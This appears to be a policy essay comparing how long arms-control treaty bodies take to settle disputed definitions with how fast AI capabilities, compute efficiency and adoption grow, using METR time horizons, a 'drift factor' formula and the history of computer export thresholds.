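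Each of these small edits changes which weapons the definition covers. For example, delegations spent much of the September 2025 session arguing over the word "identify". Each task added to the list narrows the definition, because a machine must do all of them alone to qualify. Suppose a soldier looks at a screen and labels ten objects as tanks, then the machine chooses which ones to hit and fires. This is an autonomous weapon under the first version but arguably not under the second, because a person identified the targets.

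According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored "identify" in the December text and added a subparagraph to address the concern this raised. The subparagraph made clear that a system still falls within the characterization if an operator has only set the target's parameters. Without it, a state could instruct a weapon to attack any tank in a valley and deny that the weapon was autonomous. Delegates were still unsure of this point on the last night, so the chair had to explain the paragraph before anyone had adopted it. In an automatic UN transcript, the chair says that a system stays within the characterization if a human names only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it.

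Sari doubts that the final wording, "operating together", is equivalent to "functionally integrated", the term it replaced. Under the old term, a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded because the battery can fire without the data. The chair told delegates that the new wording means the same and merely avoids a term that they understood in different ways. A post on EJIL: Talk! disputes this because modern forces link sensors, analysis software and weapons in networks. The part that finds a target in one attack may play no role in the next, so nobody could say in advance which parts make up "the weapon".

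The word "capable" widens the characterization further. Read literally, it covers a component that could contribute to an attack even if it never does, so states might have to put ordinary sensors through the legal review required for new weapons. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, had earlier raised the opposite concern, that the rolling text of the time would not cover AI tools that only advise a human on targets, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. On Sari's reading, a change of a few words, made in one week, might bring some of these tools back in, at least where an autonomous weapon is part of the same network.

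In den Bosch told delegates that the characterization was meant "to withstand the test of time". It may, because it is tied to a function rather than a technology. It is also vague where delegations disagreed, and vague wording lasts partly because states can keep disagreeing about what it means.

To reach consensus among all 128 parties on a non-binding text, the states that wanted a stronger one made concessions in the final hours. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The text lost its references to the design and development of the weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Reuters'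 *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how humans exercise judgment.

Meanwhile, support for opening negotiations grew quickly. By the end of 2025, 46 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, or about 55% of its membership. That would have been enough to start negotiations in a body that decides by majority.

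### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Farge reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words, finishing after four on Saturday morning.

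The parties gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. They did not decide whether it will be binding and left the experts to make recommendations on that, including whether it should become a protocol, according to A News. Procedural disputes also kept the review conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing treaty.

Accounts of the outcome differ, mostly because of that one verb. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thoeni, spoke of launching "the elaboration of an international instrument". ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to open formal negotiations, while the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls it an agreement to extend discussions. The International Committee of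 the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

The cautious accounts are probably more accurate. In 2021 the parties had already told the experts to "elaborate" possible measures, and no treaty resulted. This time the experts are to elaborate an instrument, which is real progress, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding one was "still open". But any state that dislikes the result in 2028 can block it. If the experts use their full two years, as they have before, the talks will have lasted more than fourteen years by then.

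### Testing the explanations against each other

Seven cases are too few for statistics, but some are similar enough to compare usefully. The five most common explanations for delay are the decision rule, the number of parties, the military stakes, the lack of a triggering event, and the lack of anything to trade.

The number of parties is the weakest explanation for how long a change takes. Twenty-two states settled the CFE dispute in seven months, while two governments, joined late by three other former Soviet republics, needed almost four years to settle theirs over missile defence. Those two could meet whenever they liked and had no third parties to satisfy.

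The subject of the negotiations may better explain that gap. The Soviet tanks existed and people could count them. A THAAD interceptor did not hit a target in a test until June 1999, almost two years after the ministers signed, so the delegations in the ABM talks were arguing over what a machine might later be able to do. They eventually defined the system by what its owner had tested it against. Anyone who wants to ban an AI capability, rather than a use, faces the same difficulty.

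Military stakes explain less of the delay than one would expect. The ABM dispute touched on nuclear deterrence and took 46 months. The Wassenaar dispute mainly concerned security researchers and their employers, and took 31 months. The limit on mixtures had almost no military importance and took over twelve years. Commercial interests and neglect seem able to delay a change in definition about as much as military concerns can. Military stakes may matter more after a decision. The missile defence texts never took effect, and the military powers have so far kept the autonomous weapons text from becoming binding.

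Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in March 2026 that crises speed up decisions. The Novichok listing fits this argument well, but the Moscow theatre siege does not. It happened under the same convention, and a toxic chemical killed far more people than in Salisbury, yet the members took 19 years to agree on what the treaty meant for such chemicals. After Salisbury, Britain accused a foreign state of an attack on British soil, and no government defended the use of nerve agents against civilians. In Moscow, by contrast, a government had used a chemical on its own territory to end a hostage crisis, and other governments wanted to keep similar options for their own police.

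A crisis can also make agreement harder. Farge notes growing alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, which ought to speed up a decision, but a weapon that proves useful in a war also gives its owners another reason to keep it. Chatham House's argument probably holds when a crisis pushes all the governments that matter in the same direction. It would be rash to count on that for AI, where an incident might frighten some governments and persuade others that they need the technology more urgently. The argument also looks stronger than it is because historians remember the crises that led to decisions better than those that led to nothing.

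The most informative comparison is perhaps between the CFE dispute and the talks on autonomous weapons. Both required consensus, and Moscow was a main holdout in both. In 1991 the Soviet Union wanted the CFE Treaty in force because it also limited Western armies, including that of a newly united Germany. It also wanted a nuclear arms treaty with Washington, which the two presidents signed six weeks after the tank dispute ended. Western governments withheld something Moscow valued.

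No one has anything comparable to withhold over autonomous weapons. According to the UN transcript, the Russian delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that his government saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that existing law already applied in full, so Russia gets the outcome it prefers if the talks fail. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union of 1991 was close to collapse and needed Western goodwill in a way that today's Russia doesn't. Bargaining chips can also cause delays. Russia held up the finished half of the missile defence deal for nearly a year to get the other half.

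The remaining explanation is the decision rule, on which the evidence is mixed. The fastest case in the table ran under consensus, while the slowest took 19 years and ended in a vote that members could have held at any time. They didn't vote sooner because the OPCW's members had long preferred to decide everything by consensus. They began voting regularly on major questions only in 2018, after disputes over Syria and Salisbury had split them. The right to vote therefore does little until a majority is willing to use it. Once a majority was willing, ten opponents could not stop the 2021 decision, whereas any one of them could have stopped it under the CCW's consensus rule.

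### Procedure or disagreement

Campaigners and diplomats draw different lessons from this record. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes deputy director Verity Coyle, who blames years of stalemate largely on states "weaponizing the consensus-based decision-making". On this view, the rules prevent the majority from getting what it wants. According to ABC Color, Russia, the United States and Israel blocked the talks mainly because they did not want the future instrument to be binding, and different rules would not have changed their minds.

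Both accounts are true of November 2026. Cases where the rule changed but the disagreement stayed help separate them. The CCW's parties failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1996. In October of that year Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention, and by December 1997 more than 120 of them had signed a treaty. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and 15 months later the states that joined it had adopted a text and settled a difficult definition. To be exempt from the ban, a munition must, among other things, hold fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms and can detect and engage a single target.

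So procedure matters a great deal for speed. However, the states that would have blocked the text stayed out, and neither treaty includes the United States, Russia or China. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider this route for autonomous weapons. It would probably produce a definition within a couple of years. It would suit an AI red line less well, since a few countries host nearly all the leading developers and a treaty without those countries would regulate very little.

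Bodies that work by consensus can still reach agreement once the main disagreement is settled. The CFE signatories worked by consensus and finished in seven months once Moscow had decided to settle. The experts on autonomous weapons also adopted their characterization by consensus, after the objectors had obtained their cuts. Delays seem to start with disagreement. The decision rule then strongly affects whether they end in a weak text that everyone accepts, a stronger one without the objectors, or more talks.

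Procedure also causes delays when nobody is obstructing. Wassenaar's members changed their lists once a year, so a correction that fell short in December 2016 had to wait until December 2017. More meetings would help in cases like that, but it is less clear that they would have helped with autonomous weapons, where delegations had three years and still left the decisive bargaining for the last night. Austria's delegate similarly argued in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Two months later the conference extended the experts' work without promising a treaty.

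### Why an average would mislead

The six settled cases in the table took 7, 21, 31, 46, 151 and 229 months, a spread too wide for one average to summarize well. Their mean is 81 months, or nearly seven years, and their median is about 38 months.

Both figures are too low, because a case enters the calculation only when it ends, and the slowest cases have not ended. In 2020, for example, the dispute over aerosolised chemicals was already 17 years old but still unsettled, so the mean for settled cases excluded it and was 51 months. A year later the members settled it and the mean rose to 81 months, even though the speed of treaty bodies had not changed.

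The median can include cases that are still open because it depends only on the order of the durations. The talks on autonomous weapons have already lasted 151 months, and including them raises the median from 38 months to 46. The phrase "method of warfare", undefined in the Chemical Weapons Convention, might count as another open case, dating from 1997, unless the drafters wanted it vague. Counting it too would raise the median to about 98 months, or more than eight years.

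A single debatable case can therefore double the result. The sample also includes only cases that diplomats and scholars found worth writing about, so it would never include a definition that an inspector quietly settled with a member state within two weeks. That bias works in the opposite direction, making treaty bodies look slower than they are. The range is safer to use than any average. Changing a definition takes about seven months when the holdout wants something from the others, and well over a decade when it does not or when nobody is in a hurry.

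## How fast AI progress makes a definition out of date

Seven months is quick for a treaty body. Whether it is quick enough for AI depends on how much AI changes in that time, which depends on what we measure.

People who discuss the speed of AI often confuse capability, efficiency and deployment. Capability is what the best systems can do. Efficiency determines how much computing a developer needs to build a system of a given capability, and deployment is how widely people and firms use them. A ban on systems that can break into a power grid concerns capability, and a ban on mass surveillance by the police concerns deployment. A limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, goes out of date as training becomes more efficient.

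### Capability

The most useful measure for this purpose is the time horizon published by METR, a US non-profit that tests AI systems, because METR also reports how long it takes to double. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks and times the ones who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

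The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated it with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found that the doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. It was 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 320 minutes. These figures are approximate because METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026.

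METR published its newest results, on public models' abilities in AI research, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

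Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason through a problem before answering. The first of these models scored about 137. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 beats it on software tests, so which model is most capable depends on the test.

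The index rises in a straight line, so it has no doubling time. However, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. These results fit METR's recent estimates but don't confirm them independently, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested.

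Progress may also have sped up in the past year. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to measure how much AI was accelerating its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 the company had published earlier, mainly because METR could include unreleased models. Outsiders, including any treaty body, would have seen the lower figure.

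Nobody outside Anthropic can check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The researchers attribute about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and are confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

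### The compute a given ability requires

A treaty's compute limit can cover less over time even if the number stays the same. If engineers find a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the arithmetic, a model that the drafters meant to cover can fall below the limit.

Epoch AI estimates this effect by combining its capability index with data on how much compute developers used for each model. It then uses a statistical analysis to divide the improvement between extra compute and better software. The result depends on which models and abilities the analysis includes, so any single rate is a simplification. A reasonable working assumption is that efficiency triples every year, or doubles every 7.6 months.

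That assumption may now be too low for the leading developers. If METR is right that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, better methods probably account for a good part of it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls gains in compute efficiency "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research.

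A badly chosen measure can also barely change while capability grows. In late 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for its models, which measure how well they predict text, with lower scores being better. The scores were taken after the first stage of training, before the later stages that teach models to reason and carry out tasks. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The blogger thezvi points out that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI made nearly all its progress in the later stages of training. Over much the same period, METR's time horizon for the best models grew about ninety-fold, yet a red line defined by log-perplexity would have seemed up to date throughout.

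### Deployment

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, according to Fortune (2024). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that it was 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

These figures do not form a single trend, because the Bureau changed its definition. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and that it now asks whether the firm uses AI in "any of its business functions". The new question covers a firm that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements, which the old one arguably did not.

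The growth rate is more reliable when measured within one version of the question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Growth seems to have slowed since then. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts adoption between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

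Use is growing much faster inside the AI companies. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) A ban on AI systems that build their own successors would concern a handful of companies like OpenAI, and the national average barely reflects how much they use AI.

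### The drift factor

The drift factor, D, is how many times larger a measured AI quantity has become while a definition waited to be settled. If settlement takes a time L and the quantity doubles every T, then

D = 2^(L/T)

For example, if the delay is 12 months and the doubling time is four months, three doublings occur, so D is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

In the treaty record, the dispute over Soviet tanks lasted 207 days. The Novichok listing took 633 days to be decided and 826 days in all to take legal effect. The 826-day delay may matter most in practice, because states don't have to obey a new rule until it is legally binding.

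| Measured quantity | Doubling time | D after 207 days | D after 633 days | D after 826 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, METR's fit since 2024 | 89 days | 5 | 140 | 620 |
| Time horizon, recent estimates | 4 months | 3 | 37 | 110 |
| Time horizon, trend since 2019 | 7 months | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Ability per unit of compute, if it triples yearly | 7.6 months | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Share of US firms using AI, at the rate to September 2025 | 16 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

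Suppose diplomats notice a gap in an AI treaty when the best model can do tasks that take a person one hour, and they take as long to close it as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took with Novichoks. If the length of the tasks the best model can do doubles every four months, it will reach 37 hours when they decide and 110 hours when the decision takes effect. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours when they decide and 15 hours when the decision takes effect.

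The same calculation applies to a compute limit. If a treaty caps training at 10^26 operations, a developer could train an equally capable model 826 days later with about a twelfth of that compute, or roughly 8 × 10^24 operations, well below the cap.

Turning the formula round gives the time a body has for a chosen amount of drift:

L = T × log₂(D)

To keep D below 2, the body must decide within one doubling time, which is four months at the faster rate and seven at the slower one. If it can accept a tenfold change, it has 3.3 doubling times, or between 13 and 23 months. The tank dispute just meets the seven-month limit but misses the four-month one.

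Even if every state cooperated, a definition might still fail to keep up. An uncontested change to the chemical schedules takes roughly 180 days, not counting the wait for a proposal or for legal effect. In that time, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 at the slower rate and 2.8 at the faster. A factor of two is an arbitrary standard, though, and some definitions could tolerate much more growth.

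The formula becomes useless for the slowest cases, such as the limit on chemical mixtures, which took 151 months. In that time, a horizon of one working week would grow to about 4.6 billion working years with a four-month doubling time, or about 62,000 with a seven-month one. Neither number is meaningful, because nobody could time a person on such a task, and METR's data go back only to 2019, too short a period to show that any trend can last 12 years. The results also differ by a factor of about 74,000 because the two estimates of the doubling time are three months apart. The formula fails even sooner for adoption by firms, since a share of 18% growing by 68% a year would pass 100% in a little over three years.

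D is therefore best used for delays of up to two or perhaps three years. For longer delays, one can say only that the drafters' understanding of the technology will be badly out of date.

### A benchmark overtaken in half a year

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a measure can stop being useful. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark in March 2026 as a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI model at the time scored about 0.5%, according to the foundation. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

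On 3 September the foundation published two scores it had obtained for GPT-6 Astra using different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that presents the task and manages what the model can remember. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% and calls the benchmark saturated. The foundation treats the 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

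Even on the lower figure, the best score rose from almost nothing to well over half in less time than the 207 days that diplomats needed for the Soviet tanks. The gap between the harnesses would also be a problem for a treaty. If a treaty had set a red line at scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, the same model would have crossed it under one harness but not another on the same day. The parties would have had to agree on which harness counts before they could say whether anyone had broken the rule.

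The benchmark's designers wanted it to be hard for AI, so a rapid rise from near zero partly reflects companies working on the weakness it tests. But experts have misjudged other measures too. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

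Cotra (2026) describes a similar mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a model released in February, and she considered her forecast much too low. Diplomats who draft a capability threshold will probably misjudge it too, since even specialists who work on these measurements every day can be wrong within weeks.

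### Objections to the drift factor

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the January set of tasks. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The 12-hour figure that overtook Cotra's forecast had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks are longer, but METR also warns in the title of its post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

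The drift factor D is sensitive to errors in the doubling time, which is in the exponent. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the 633-day Novichok delay, that change raises D from 14 to 28, so D is a rough order of magnitude at best. However, D would fall below 2 only if the doubling time were nearly 21 months or more, about three times the longest estimate METR has published for its full series.

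A time horizon 37 times as long does not make a system 37 times as dangerous, so D should never be used as a measure of danger. A dangerous ability can appear suddenly. On the British hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successor GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished. Other abilities have hardly appeared at all. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

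METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR also looked at other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A treaty body would need the doubling time of the particular ability its red line covers. Abilities such as manipulation or evading human control have no doubling time as well established as METR's.

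Naam argues that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using the companies' own data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Based on the benchmark trend, they would be expected to succeed that often on tasks more than 30 times as long. Hong (2026) also found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

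A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not change D, because D compares a quantity with its own earlier value. If real-world horizons are always 30 times shorter but double just as often, definitions go out of date equally fast. Naam's more serious claim is that real-world ability also grows more slowly than benchmark performance, and he finds that the gap widened between June and October.

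OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that fairly low success rate, the horizon had more than doubled in seven months, which fits METR's slower rate and possibly a faster one. This comparison is rough because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

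Slow adoption by firms is a better reason for calm, but only for some red lines. If a ban covers a common commercial use, the last row of the table applies, and the practice becomes two or three times as widespread during a two-year delay. That is bad, but an arms control body could probably cope with it. The national average rate of adoption is irrelevant if the ban covers something that one army, police force or criminal group could do alone.

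Forecasters disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Most people in the AI safety community still expect extreme risks to be years away, and many outside it dispute the premises. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

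There is also a reasonable case that progress will slow. Developers achieved some of their recent gains by quickly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of total compute, its share cannot keep growing at that pace, so its compute cannot keep growing faster than the total.

Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt were too cautious. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than a hundred.

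The formula can at least show how much the dispute matters. If the doubling time fell to two months, even the 207-day delay would give a drift factor of about 11. If it rose to 14 months, the 633-day delay would give a factor of less than 3, and the Novichok timetable would look almost adequate. Treaty drafters would have to choose their procedures without knowing which doubling time is right.

Finally, developers can slow down by choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it paused training again until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press. But by early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

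Pauses of this length hardly affect the drift factor, D. With a four-month doubling time, a two-week stop in all progress during a 633-day delay would have lowered D from 37 to 34. Progress did not stop, however, because other companies kept training. D would halve only if every leading developer paused for a full doubling time.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits, defined partly in terms of log-perplexity, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. If the companies kept to such a limit, and it tracked the abilities that a red line covers, diplomats would have time to settle the red line's wording before models advanced further. But the companies would first have to agree on how to define the limit.

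## Which kinds of definition last: thresholds, lists, purposes and behaviours

How quickly a definition goes out of date depends largely on what it refers to. A limit on the length of task an AI model can complete would cover very different systems a year later, but a rule that chatbots must not claim to be human would mean much the same in ten years. Drafters can define what they want to ban in four main ways, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses all of them.

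| Kind of definition | Example from the Chemical Weapons Convention | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | The 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year below which research laboratories are exempt | The quantity grows everywhere, or stops matching the danger |
| List of items | The three schedules | Somebody makes an item that is not on the list |
| Purpose | A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose | Governments disagree about which purposes are acceptable |
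| Behaviour or effect | A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm | The same harm comes about in another way, or the behaviour becomes normal |

The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already defined a toxic chemical by its effects, and negotiators kept that definition in the final treaty. It remains useful because new poisons harm people in much the same ways as old ones. But definitions by effect can still be vague. The same draft defined a riot control agent by effects that disappear "within a short time" after exposure, and did not specify a time limit.

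### Export limits on fast computers

Numerical thresholds have the best-documented history of going out of date. For decades the United States has required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because weapons designers can use them. Until 2006 officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the successive limits. From 1996 on, the limits in the table are for the group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

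| Date | Speed above which exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

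GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002 that raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. On average, the limit doubled about once a year, more slowly than METR's time horizons have been doubling.

Ordinary computers kept exceeding the performance limits. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit and three to six times the 1996 limit for military buyers. Buyers could also exceed the limits by linking small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters built from freely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit was 28,000. One research centre in India, a country the limit was meant to restrict, had built its own cluster.

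Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, and a Pentagon analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single fast machine. But the limit applied to one computer at a time, so it was no longer a guide to how much computing power a country could get.

The officials who set the limits had largely stopped trying to measure danger. In August 2000 they asked the industry what it expected to sell over the next six months. The industry forecast an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS for early 2001, so the officials set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the change into the regulations, gives technological progress in the computer industry as the reason. The president's justification to Congress covered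 only 22 of the 172 military applications that a government study had found running on computers up to that speed.

A computer remains just as useful for designing weapons after a faster one goes on sale. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. By 2000 anyone could export a machine almost 30 times as fast to Russia without a licence. The Pentagon later argued that most exported computers would be obsolete within three to six years anyway. The auditors replied that a machine the US government no longer wants may still be useful to another country's military.

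Officials sometimes raised the limit too far as well. They justified the January 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten manufacturers would soon be selling servers of about that speed. When GAO asked the manufacturers that May, only Unisys was making one. The United States had also raised the limit without waiting for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree, and State Department officials told GAO that this might make it harder to reach consensus on other export controls.

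Even one government acting alone could hardly keep up. A 1998 US law required exporters to give notice of computer sales above a separate speed level, and the president could raise that level only six months after reporting to Congress. The wait for one increase, to 6,500 MTOPS, ended on 1 February 2000, the same day the administration announced the next. That increase took effect on 14 August, 16 days before the president announced a third. In its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the US Commerce Department also admits that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS level in another part of the rules while raising the main limit.

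### Changing the measure

Raising the threshold could not fix a poor measure. A Stanford study from late 1995 found that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffective, according to a 1998 GAO report. The study also called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. The formula counted the short, simple calculations that cheap multimedia chips did in abundance, which could double a machine's apparent power for scientific work. It also treated a stack of ordinary processors as equivalent to a specialised supercomputer.

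People proposed alternatives from 1999 on, but each had its own problems of definition or required companies to disclose more trade secrets. The US government tested computers in 2004 and proposed a new formula to Wassenaar in April 2005. The members agreed to it eight months later, in December, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006. As with the Novichok listing, much of the delay came before anyone filed a proposal. The US proposal came about six years after people began suggesting alternatives and almost ten years after the Stanford study.

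The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision calculations. It multiplies a computer's speed by 0.9 if the computer has vector processors, which apply one operation to a row of numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops allowed a vector machine about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and an ordinary one 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). This let officials control the specialised machines that worried them most without restricting every large office system.

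It was a better measure, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75 over other values. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers for which the government had required export licences with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The new limit also went out of date, and Wassenaar's members raised it in December 2015. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) shows that the United States adopted the increase the following September.

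With a threshold, an exporter could at least work out whether a computer was over the limit. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure everyone could apply was better than none. The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, have the same advantage and probably the same weakness.

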